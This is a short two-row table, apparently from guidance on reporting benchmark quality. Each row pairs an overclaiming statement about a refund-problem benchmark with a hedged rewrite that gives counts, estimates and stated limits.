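| "We have removed all the errors." | "We removed the nine faulty items we found. We estimate that about 176 of the 3,900 unread items would fail the same review. The true number of faults may be higher, because our reviewers missed four of 20 planted errors." |
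| "The benchmark covers every kind of refund problem." | "The benchmark has items for 11 of the 12 combinations of category and outcome in our blueprint. We have not compared it with real refund claims." |
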